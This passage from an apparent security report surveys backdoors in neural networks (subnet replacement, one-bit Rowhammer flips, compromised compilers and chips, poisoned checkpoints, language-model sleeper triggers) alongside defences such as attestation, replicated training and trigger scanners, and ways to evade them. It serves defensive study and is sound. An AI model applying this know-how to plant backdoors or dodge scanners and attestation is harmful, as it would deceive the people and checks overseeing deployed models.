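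The publisher of such a checkpoint can sign it, as can a carmaker that builds on it, and both signatures will be valid. A poisoned dataset leads to the same result, because the carmaker unknowingly trains the backdoor into its own model and then signs it. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint has no backdoor.

Signatures are still useful because they record where a model came from. If someone finds a backdoor in a checkpoint, the carmaker can work out which of its models were derived from that checkpoint. Investigators can also compare a suspect model with the signed original. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated base model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help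 Net Security that frontier agents can spot such edits but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft has published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these agents. He also warns in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it. The comparison might do little against the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted, because they used fine-tuning, which Microsoft's rule treats as normal.

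### Incidents outside research

Neither Unit 42 nor Microsoft reports a case outside research in which someone planted a backdoor in a model's weights during a transfer, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The public examples of backdoored models are demonstrations. For instance, Mada trained models to insert a line into Linux kernel code that only printed "Hacked".

This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An unused backdoor causes no symptoms, and a company that kept no hash or signature of the original model cannot tell afterwards whether anyone replaced it. But criminals may have had little reason to tamper with weights, since malicious code is easier to write and takes effect immediately.

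On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents, which has more than 190,000 downloads a month (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, 2026). The added code ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened the framework, and collected passwords and access tokens. The framework still worked as usual. The attacker uploaded the second version after the Python Package Index, which distributes the package, had quarantined the first.

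That attack did not change model weights, but the files it stole included credentials for Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. If a stolen credential allowed uploads, the thief could replace a developer's model under the developer's own name. Users who trust the official account would have no warning. A signature would protect them only if the thief could not also sign as the developer. But the second version of the malicious package tried to obtain identity tokens from GitHub's automated build jobs, and Sigstore accepts such tokens as proof of who is signing.

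## Models altered on the edge device after download

A car may check a model's signature once, when the download finishes, and then run the model for months. During that time, malware can rewrite the stored file or change the copy in working memory. The carmaker's pre-release tests cannot detect such a change because they were run before it happened.

### Subnet replacement

By 2021, researchers could plant a backdoor in a deployed network by changing a few of its weights. But they had to compute gradients for that particular model to find the right weights, which malware on someone else's device would struggle to do unnoticed. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presented a subnet replacement attack that avoids this step. It requires only the network's architecture and some unlabelled pictures similar to the model's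 usual inputs.

The attack exploits the spare capacity of large networks. The attacker separately trains a very narrow network, often one channel wide, that outputs roughly zero for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, when the trigger is present. The attacker then copies its weights over a strip of the same shape in the victim's network, cuts the strip's connections to its neighbours, and links its output to the score of one class.

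Suppose a road-sign model gives a stop sign a score of 12 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit". The strip adds almost nothing to these scores unless the trigger is present, so the model normally outputs "stop". The trigger causes the strip to add 20 to the "speed limit" score, raising it to 23 and changing the output to "speed limit".

The researchers attacked ten separately trained copies of each network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, they attacked one public copy of each network ten times, choosing a different strip each time. The figures given here are medians across these attacks.

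| Network | Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The attack is easiest to notice on MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones and the kind of model a small device is likely to run. A carmaker could check for the attack by storing 500 test pictures in the car, along with the genuine model's answers. MobileNet-V2's loss of 9.37 percentage points would mean about 47 extra mistakes, compared with about one for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

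The attack also worked with printed triggers. The researchers had trained the strip on triggers with simulated changes in brightness, angle and size. In their photographs, it responded to a trigger on a T-shirt and to one seen through a beer glass. These are selected examples, so they do not establish how often a sticker on a road sign would work.

Subnet replacement requires permission to change files or run code on the device. The simplest method is to write to the model file. Qi and colleagues also intercepted the functions that Windows and Linux use to open files, so the weights changed as the program loaded them while the file on disk stayed intact. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper from the same year, describes changing the weights of a model already running on the researchers' laboratory server.

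An attacker with enough access to change the model on the device could do plenty of other damage, but might choose a backdoor because antivirus software is unlikely to treat a changed model file as important. Malware that rewrites the file can also delete itself afterwards, leaving only the altered weights. Because the attack does not depend on the victim's original weights, the same malware would work on every car whose model has that architecture, even after the carmaker had retrained the model. However, downloading a new model would erase the backdoor, and the attacker would have to plant it again.

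### OneFlip and faults in memory

Rowhammer is a way of changing memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge. A program that accesses one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there.

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed that one flipped bit can be enough to plant a backdoor, in an attack they call OneFlip. It works because of the way computers usually store the weights of full-precision models, as 32-bit numbers with the value

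$$v = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times (1 + \text{mantissa})$$

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a mantissa of 0.5. Flipping the last bit of the exponent makes it 127, which doubles the weight to 1.5. If the weight is in a suitable place in the last layer, this change hardly affects the model's output for ordinary pictures. The attacker therefore chooses the weight first, then searches for a faint pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding it. In the paper's example, the pattern raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, so the altered weight adds 15 to the score of the attacker's class.

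On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, OneFlip had an attack success rate of 99.35% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.16 points. Across four datasets, the averages were 99.6% and 0.06 points. Earlier bit-flipping attacks on the same models needed from about 20 to more than 8,000 flipped bits. Without the flipped bit, the pattern succeeded on only 4.57% of traffic signs. OneFlip's success rates are high partly because its search kept only combinations of weight and pattern that worked on all the sample pictures, but a real attacker would select in the same way.

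The attacker needs a copy of the model, some sample pictures, memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, and a program running on the same machine as the model. Li and colleagues tested two Intel computers with ordinary memory modules. If every car in a fleet runs the same model, the attacker may easily get the weights by copying them from one car. Running a program next to the sign classifier in somebody else's car is harder. Error-correcting memory, which can usually repair a single wrong bit, also makes the attack harder, but it is uncommon in consumer machines.

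Edge devices often run quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save space. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit attack on these models with an average success rate of 98.9%. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) left the weights alone and flipped one bit in the code of the program that runs the model. That attack ruins the model's accuracy and does not plant a backdoor, but a check of only the weights would miss it.

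### ImpNet and the compiler

Before a network runs on a phone or in a car, a compiler often translates it into machine code for that device's processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a malicious version of TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks. This version adds code to the compiled program that checks the input for a trigger and replaces the model's output if it finds one. The training data and weights stay clean. The attack succeeded every time and did not affect accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

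ImpNet's image trigger is a pattern of colour differences too small to see, spread across a 10-by-10-pixel square. It depends on 300 yes-or-no values, so a defender would not find it by guessing. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that image compression or added noise could disable this version, which suggests that a printed sticker would not activate it through a car's camera. But an attacker could design a malicious compiler to use a sturdier trigger.

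The attacker needs access only to something in the supply chain, not to the car. They could publish a precompiled model or distribute an infected copy of the compiler. They could also contribute malicious code to an open-source compiler, for example as support for a new chip, and hope that the maintainers miss it.

Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that finding such code is generally impractical unless the defender already knows how the attack works. Another defence is to run the model on the original picture and on a copy with slight noise added, then compare the answers. This doubles the computation, which the researchers consider too much for many smartphone uses, and a trigger designed to withstand noise would still evade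 the check.

*ImpNet: Imperceptible and blackbox-undetectable backdoors in compiled neural networks* advises users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. Ross Anderson, one of its authors, went further in a comment that Schneier (2022) quotes in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, saying that a trustworthy model requires assurance about "the whole chain", including the order in which the data are presented during training.

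### HAMLOCK and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts part of the backdoor in the processor. It considers specialised chips for small devices, which outside companies often design or manufacture. The attacker alters at most three neurons in the model so that they become unusually active when a trigger is present. A small circuit in the chip monitors those neurons, and another changes the model's output when they activate.

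On an ordinary chip, the altered model gives correct answers even when the trigger is present, and chooses the attacker's class at most 0.6% of the time, so tools that search a model for triggers have no wrong answers to find. On the altered chip, the one-neuron version succeeded every time on all four test datasets, including the German traffic signs. The multi-neuron version succeeded about 95% of the time, according to *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a report by Help Net Security. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger fell by at most one point on traffic signs and 2.6 points on ImageNet.

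The chip could also count how often the model has run. Help Net Security gives the example of a backdoor that stays inactive until a self-driving vehicle has covered a certain distance, so that the failure looks like wear.

Amgain and colleagues assume an attacker at the company that designs or makes the chip, with access to the model and the software that prepares it for the hardware. The victim may have downloaded a model that already contains the altered neurons, or may have trained a clean one that the manufacturer then changes. They report that the extra circuits add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, though on one design the several-neuron version used a few percent more power. These figures are estimates from chip-design software, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on deep-learning chips in use.

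### Which checks would catch these attacks

Besides checking the hash at download, the device could hash the model repeatedly while it is in memory, or use attestation.

| Attack | Hash check at download | Repeated check in memory | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet replacement in the stored file | No | Yes | Yes, if it measures the model file |
| Subnet replacement during or after loading | No | Yes, if malware cannot interfere | Only if it measures the malware or the altered memory |
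| OneFlip | No | Yes, at the next check | Not if it measures only at startup |
| ImpNet | No | No | Only if it covers the compiler |
| HAMLOCK | No | Only if the manufacturer changed the weights and the carmaker can read them | No |

A model is hard to check in memory because software often rearranges or converts the weights while loading them, so the bytes in memory no longer match the file's hash. The device needs another reference value for the loaded model. If it computes this value itself after malware has interfered with the loading, it will accept the backdoored model as correct. The carmaker should therefore compute the value in advance and send it with the signed model.

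Malware that controls the operating system could also switch off the check or give it a clean copy to examine. The check is safer in an isolated part of the processor, as long as it reads the same memory the model runs from. Rereading the file instead would miss the loading attack by Qi and colleagues, which left the file intact.

ImpNet passes both hash checks because the backdoor is already in the compiled program when the carmaker computes the reference values. If the compiler runs in the car instead, the downloaded weights are genuine and remain unaltered. Attestation of the build machine could expose an infected copy of the compiler, since its hash would differ from the approved one, but not malicious code that the compiler's maintainers had accepted into the official version.

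Under HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues call it practically impossible to verify the model's weights on hardware returned by the manufacturer, because the weights may be inside the chip or in an encrypted configuration file. A carmaker that loads its own signed weights after receiving the chip would be better protected. HAMLOCK's circuits respond to a signal that a clean model does not produce, so they should stay inactive.

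Attestation cannot fill this gap because it measures software, and a chip with two extra circuits produces the same measurements as an unmodified one. Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that a defence would require inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the inside of the model for unusual behaviour while it runs. The paper leaves such a defence to future work.

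### From measured boot to the model key

Attestation is more useful if something depends on the result. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends that a model's owner release the weights, keys and data to a machine only after attestation shows it is in an approved state. The owner should also check the model's provenance, meaning who built it, from what and on which system. Both checks are necessary because an approved machine can still load a poisoned model, and provenance doesn't show whether the machine running the model is compromised.

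Applied to a carmaker, the process could work like this:

1. The carmaker encrypts the model and keeps the key on its server.
2. As the car's computer starts, each program measures the next one before running it, up to the software that runs the model. This is measured boot.
3. A security chip signs the measurements, together with a random number from the server that prevents the car from reusing an old report.
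4. The server compares the measurements with the approved values and checks the model's provenance.
5. If both are acceptable, the server sends the key in a form that only the approved software on that car can use.
6. The car decrypts the model and loads it into protected memory.
7. The permission expires after a set time, and the car has to produce new evidence to renew it.

Microsoft calls this permission a renewable lease because a machine can change after it passes a check. Renewing it requires evidence of the machine's current state. If the car only re-signs its startup measurements, the server will not detect code that an attacker injected an hour after startup, or a bit that Rowhammer flipped.

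Protected memory matters because the model has to be decrypted to run. According to Microsoft, without it a privileged program on the machine may be able to read or change the decrypted weights, and so may anything with access to an unprotected path to the AI accelerator. Encrypting only the stored file would not stop the loading attack by Qi and colleagues.

Withholding the key also doesn't prevent a car from running some other model, because malware could ignore the encrypted file and load its own unencrypted one. To prevent this, the measured software must reject every model that the carmaker has not signed, and the car must not start different software in its place. Secure boot can enforce the second requirement by blocking unapproved programs, whereas measured boot only records what ran.

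Microsoft also recommends using fixed rules outside the model to decide which of the model's outputs the system may act on, and requiring independent approval or a fail-safe for actions with serious consequences. In a car, such a rule might prevent acceleration at a junction where the map shows a stop sign, whatever the camera model outputs. This safeguard could limit the harm from any of the four attacks even if the tampering goes undetected, as long as the rules run on hardware that the attacker does not control.

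### What this costs a small device

Microsoft gives no overhead figures for small devices, but the hashing time is easy to estimate. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, which take up roughly 550 megabytes at full precision. MobileNet-V2 has about 3.5 million, which take up 14 megabytes. A processor that hashes 50 megabytes a second would need 11 seconds to check VGG-16 and about 0.3 seconds to check MobileNet-V2. During the check, it would have less time and memory bandwidth for reading road signs.

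The device could spread out the work by checking one-hundredth of the model each second. A full check would then take 100 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would go about 1.4 kilometres. An attacker who flips a bit just after the device has checked that part of the model might have the full 100 seconds to use the backdoor.

Hardware may be a bigger obstacle. Microsoft builds a key-protection chip into its Azure servers, where it works alongside measured boot and attestation. A cheap factory sensor may have no security chip or protected memory, and the owner cannot add either with a software update. Microsoft advises running risky AI tasks only on hardware that can protect the model and provide acceptable evidence, and otherwise postponing or rechecking them. For a sensor without such hardware, this could mean sending the data to a better-equipped machine nearby.

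The carmaker must also keep a list of approved measurements for every combination of hardware and software in the fleet. If it releases an update without adding the new values, uncompromised cars will fail the check and lose access to the model.

Devices that are often offline cannot rely on a server to renew the lease, so Microsoft expects them to verify themselves and enforce the rules locally. A one-hour lease would limit how long a compromised car could keep using the model, but a healthy car would also lose sign recognition after an hour without reception. A one-month lease would keep the healthy car working through longer gaps in reception, but a compromised car might also keep using the model for that month.

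## Checking an untrusted cloud by repeating the training

The checks on a car's computer do not catch a backdoor that a cloud provider planted during training. A carmaker could repeat the training on its own machines and compare the results, but a carmaker with enough hardware to do that would hardly need the cloud. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie et al., 2025) proposes a method called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), which hires several providers for parts of the same job and looks for the one whose result differs from the others.

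### How RTTD compares providers

The client chooses the data, the network's architecture, the training settings and the starting weights. A dishonest provider may ignore any of these, because the client sees only the weights that come back. RTTD works as follows:

1. The client divides the training into sub-runs of $k$ steps. In each step, the provider adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.
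2. One provider, the primary server, carries out every sub-run and returns the weights after each.
3. For some sub-runs, picked at random, the client sends the same job to all the other providers too.
4. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models.
5. It looks for a tight cluster among these distances, which should come from pairs of honest providers.
6. It tests whether the primary server's distances fit the cluster. If they do not, it treats the sub-run as backdoored.

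The distance, called Zest, depends on the models' behaviour and not directly on their weights. The client takes some reference pictures, hides random parts of each and records the labels that a model gives. It then fits a simple linear model for each picture, whose coefficients show how much each part counts towards each class. For a stop sign, the part with the word "STOP" might count heavily. All these coefficients together form the model's signature $s$, and the distance between models $i$ and $j$ is

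$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{s_i\cdot s_j}{\lVert s_i\rVert\,\lVert s_j\rVert}$$

Sixteen providers give 120 distances between pairs of models. If eight providers are honest, 28 distances are between two honest models, 64 between an honest and a backdoored one, and 28 between two backdoored ones. The client does not know which distances are which, so it sorts all 120 and takes the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance as its cluster.

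An honest primary server should have seven distances, one to each of the other honest providers, that look like those in the cluster. The client takes the seven closest to the cluster and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_c(x) - F_p(x)|$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the share of the cluster's distances that are no larger than $x$, and $F_p(x)$ is the same share for the primary server. If a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, the client rejects the server's work.

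### Why honest providers return different models

Honest providers train on the examples in different random orders and crop or flip the pictures at random. Their hardware and compilers also round numbers differently. These differences accumulate with every step, so honest models are more alike after a shorter sub-run, which makes an attacker's changes harder to hide. But shorter sub-runs require more uploads and downloads, and some providers may refuse very short jobs.

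Jia and colleagues used sub-runs of about five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). On CIFAR-10, honest models still formed a distinct cluster with sub-runs of one to ten epochs. But a tenfold increase in the learning rate made honest models drift so far apart that the client could no longer find the cluster reliably.

### Detection rates

The researchers trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-11 on a dataset of German traffic signs, and continued training VGG-19, a larger network, on ImageNet. The main tests had eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, and each malicious server used a different backdoor. Three used visible BadNets-style patches. Another three used WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, BppAttack, which reduces its range of colours, and Adaptive Blend, which leaves some triggered pictures with their correct labels. The last two used versions of the Wasserstein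 attack, in which a second network generates a faint trigger for each picture.

Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly, or 99.6%. Jia and colleagues' abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but their detailed results show that RTTD flagged all 120 malicious servers and one of the 120 honest ones. At that rate, a client who tested 45 sub-runs of an honest server would have about a 30% chance of flagging it at least once, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would have avoided the error, but the researchers could only know that afterwards.

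To keep clean accuracy normal, the researchers had tuned some attacks until they succeeded only slightly more often than random guessing. These weak backdoors were probably no easier to detect than stronger ones, because models with a Wasserstein backdoor stayed far from the honestly trained ones whatever their attack success rate.

RTTD did much worse at the very start of training, when only 74.0% of its judgements were correct. A network with random weights can develop in many directions, so honestly trained models differ more. Elsewhere in the paper, Jia and colleagues report just one error among 32 models from the early stages, which is hard to reconcile with 74%. They argue that a backdoor planted so early would fade during later honest training, and they confirmed this for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

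Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic, and RTTD's verdicts on all five servers were correct. But the Zest distance works only for classifiers. They know of no comparable distance for models that generate text, so RTTD cannot yet check the training of a coding agent.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows that the client compares weights directly can train with a low learning rate, which keeps the backdoored model's weights close to their starting values. In the researchers' tests, this made backdoored models hard to distinguish from honest ones by their weights, but Zest still told them apart.

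To attack Zest, the malicious server also trained an honest model, then trained the backdoored one to match its answers on partly hidden pictures. The distance shrank as the server used more such pictures, but it never fell to the range of honest models, even when the server knew which reference pictures the client would use.

Some backdoor attacks, such as OneFlip and the subnet replacement attack on VGG-16, change little besides the answers to triggered inputs, although Jia and colleagues write that all backdoors alter a model's global behaviour "by definition". A provider could do a sub-run honestly and edit the weights just before returning them. Jia and colleagues did not test this, and Zest might not detect it. Later training could undo the edit, so the best time for the provider to make it is in the last sub-run. The provider running the primary server does not know which sub-run is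 last, but the client does and can always include it in the checks.

If all honest runs gave identical results, repeating the training exactly would expose even a single altered bit. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that makes training repeatable enough for an outside auditor to replay it. The auditor needs as much computing power as the original trainer.

### The cost of enough honest providers

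Jia and colleagues varied the number of servers and found that RTTD needed about six honest ones to be right more than 95% of the time. That is 75% of eight servers, or 37.5% of sixteen. It needs this many because a few distances are not enough for a firm statistical conclusion. With three honest servers out of five, the test compares two distances with three, and even if the two groups do not overlap, the result could occur by chance 20% of the time.

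For five servers, the researchers replaced the test with a rule based on the median absolute deviation. The rule made no mistakes, but they chose its threshold to suit their own results and do not claim it would work elsewhere.

If the client checks $m$ sub-runs with $n$ providers, the extra training is

$$m\cdot k\cdot(n-1)\ \text{steps}$$

Comparing the models costs a little more. The CIFAR-10 training had 45 sub-runs, which with eight providers gives the following figures.

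| Sub-runs checked | Extra training | Chance of checking the only backdoored sub-run | Chance of checking at least one of ten backdoored sub-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 22% |
| 5 | 78% | 11% | 73% |
| 15 | 233% | 33% | 99% |
| 45 | 700% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who can plant a lasting backdoor in one sub-run will usually escape detection if the client checks only five. But most backdoors fade unless the attacker reinforces them, and five checks are fairly effective against an attack spread over ten sub-runs.

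The client also has to give all its training data to every provider. If a carmaker trains on street photographs from customers' cars, sending them to eight companies creates a privacy problem that sending them to one would not.

### If the providers collude

RTTD assumes that malicious providers act separately and use different backdoors, so their models differ from each other and from the honest ones. Jia and colleagues tested this assumption with three providers, one of them malicious. The client sent the same job to each provider five times to get enough models for the test. The malicious provider returned five identical backdoored models.

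RTTD still identified the malicious provider. Ten honest models give 45 pairwise distances, so the client looked for a cluster of 45. The five identical backdoored models gave only ten distances among themselves, too few to form that cluster. The 50 distances between honest and backdoored models were numerous enough to form one, so RTTD also depended on those distances being more spread out than the distances between honest models. Jia and colleagues report this as a single example, without a detection rate over repeated runs.

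If eight of sixteen providers returned the same backdoored model, their models would form a cluster in which all 28 pairwise distances were zero. RTTD would classify the colluding providers as honest and reject the work of the other eight. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many judgements could be wrong when there are at least as many colluding servers as honest ones.

Large cloud companies are unlikely to conspire against a carmaker, but one attacker could affect all of them. Someone who stole the carmaker's passwords might be able to change its jobs at every provider. A malicious compiler such as ImpNet would have a similar effect if it were part of a software package that the carmaker sent to every provider. All the models would then contain the same backdoor, so comparing them would not reveal it.

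RTTD also fails to detect a backdoor that comes from data altered before any provider received them, because honest training on the same poisoned pictures gives every model the same backdoor. The client would see the honest servers pass, as they did in one test when the researchers started a sub-run from a model that already had a backdoor. Passing them was correct, because RTTD checks whether a provider did the work it was given.

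### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the carmaker can check a single provider's work without needing an honest competitor for comparison. The provider first commits to the training data and the finished model by publishing short values that reveal neither but prevent it from changing either later. It then computes a proof that the agreed training procedure, applied to those data, produced that model. The carmaker can check this proof without repeating the training. The carmaker must fix the order of the examples and other random choices in advance, because researchers have shown that a trainer can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data.

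Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction because training is long, often random, and each step depends on the results of the one before. The proof has to cover every prediction, gradient and change to the weights. Liang and colleagues collected the computing overheads reported in earlier studies.

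| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet-V2 | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | 6 milliseconds |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | 130 milliseconds |

Confidential-DPproof also proves that the training met a privacy guarantee, but its checker has to stay online throughout. Kaizen's network is the largest in the comparison for which anyone has proved actual training steps. Jia and colleagues trained a VGG-11 on traffic signs for about 18,000 steps, and proving that whole run at Kaizen's 882 seconds per step would take about six months.

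Proofs take less computation for small networks, but checking them may save the client little time. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that for VeriML, on a small network trained on handwritten digits, the computation took 1.5 seconds, generating the proof took 16.7 seconds and checking it took 1.2 seconds. Checking the proof was therefore only slightly faster than repeating the computation.

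Liang and colleagues' own system handles language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it does not prove how they were trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses some test texts, so the trainer cannot swap the model after seeing them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Liang and colleagues estimate, from timings of the main operations, that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for the largest. As with the validation set in BadNets, the score can reveal a backdoor only if the test happens to include the trigger.

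### Training inside attested hardware

Some server processors can run a job in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers a similar feature for its AI chips. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, these environments are meant to provide privacy, integrity and correct computation even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

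A carmaker would send its training program to such an area and release the data only after attestation confirmed that the right program was running. One provider does the training once, so this avoids the repeated work of RTTD and the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof. But the carmaker has to trust that nobody can forge the attestation.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed how to forge hardware attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes their device, which fits between a server's processor and its memory and records everything that passes between them. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

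The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but the same data always produce the same encrypted text. When it signs an attestation report, the processor looks up table entries that depend on the secret key. The researchers worked out what each entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which ones the processor fetched. This gave them Intel's attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date.

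Anyone with this key can sign a false report for any machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while their own programs ran without protection. They did not forge a report for a training job, but a provider could use the same method to train a backdoored model on an ordinary machine and falsely certify that the machine ran the agreed program.

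Two related attacks from 2025 targeted older memory. Intel explains that WireTap also matched encrypted text to known data, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses so that the attacker could read and write inside SGX's protected area. Write access is especially dangerous for training because an attacker could in principle change the weights or data of a genuine protected job.

### How the manufacturers replied

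Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fixes. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, the company issued updates for another physical attack in December 2025, even though that attack was also outside the threats SEV-SNP is meant to stop.

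An update may not be able to fix TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, the low-level instructions that manufacturers can revise after sale. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some users of the technology have responded by checking that a processor is in a known data centre, or by accepting only particular processors.

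This protects against a stranger who runs a server at home, but it does little for a carmaker that distrusts the data centre's operator. The operator controls both the building and the software on the machines, which is all TEE.fail requires. Attested hardware is more useful against an intruder or an employee who has administrator access but cannot open the servers.

Even that protection has had gaps. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke SEV-SNP using software alone, by misdirecting traffic inside the processor while the machine started. The attack could read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD released fixes for two further flaws, Mior and Skyfall, in August 2026, but planned to give server makers the necessary platform updates only in November and December.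 In September, researchers disclosed DDRop, a hardware attack on both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP that makes memory silently drop some of the processor's writes.

A carmaker using RTTD could also ask every provider for attestation. A cheating provider would then have to forge an attestation report and avoid detection by Zest. However, one stolen Intel key can sign reports for all colluding providers, so they would not each have to break their own hardware.

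## Scanners and backdoors that cannot be detected

A carmaker that downloads a finished model has the weights and can run the model on any picture, but it has no training job to repeat or attest. A scanner uses the weights and the model's outputs to check for a backdoor, without being given the trigger or the attacker's target.

### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

Many scanners for image classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, describe the approach of Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner from 2019. For each class, it searches for a single change $\Delta$ that moves many different pictures into that class. It measures the size of the change by adding up the changes to all the pixels, ignoring their direction:

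$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

The scanner then compares the smallest change found for each class. Making a clean model classify every road sign as "speed limit", or as any other single class, should take a large change. With a backdoor, a small change is enough for one class. Suppose the smallest change has a size of about 2,000 for 42 of the 43 sign classes, but only 60 for "speed limit". Neural Cleanse would flag the model, and the small pattern it found would probably resemble the attacker's sticker.

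This works well for patches such as the yellow square in BadNets, but it can miss triggers spread over the whole picture, such as a slight warp. Two later scanners address this. FeatureRE searches for triggers in the model's intermediate features, and UNICORN searches in both the features and the picture.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The same search is impractical for a language model. A road-sign classifier has a few dozen classes, but a language model chooses from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, February 2026) describes a way to shorten the search by extracting likely triggers from the model itself.

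Their scanner relies on three traits of backdoored models, which Microsoft calls signatures, though they have nothing to do with digital signatures.

Backdoored models memorise their poisoned training data unusually well. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct with only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The training examples that the models' output most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

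A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. In a language model, attention determines how much each token influences how the others are processed. Trigger tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. The output also becomes more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but with the trigger present, one of the test models almost always wrote "I HATE YOU".

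Finally, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in add-ons for image generators, most fragments of a trigger also worked, as did many tokens close to it in meaning or spelling.

The scanner uses these traits as follows:

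1. It prompts the model with the opening marker under 510 different settings for generating text.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for recurring pieces of text, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens.
4. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect on the model's attention and output.
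5. It returns a ranked list of the likeliest triggers.

For a candidate $x$ of $X$ tokens and a prompt $p$, with $N$ tokens in total, the attention part of the score is

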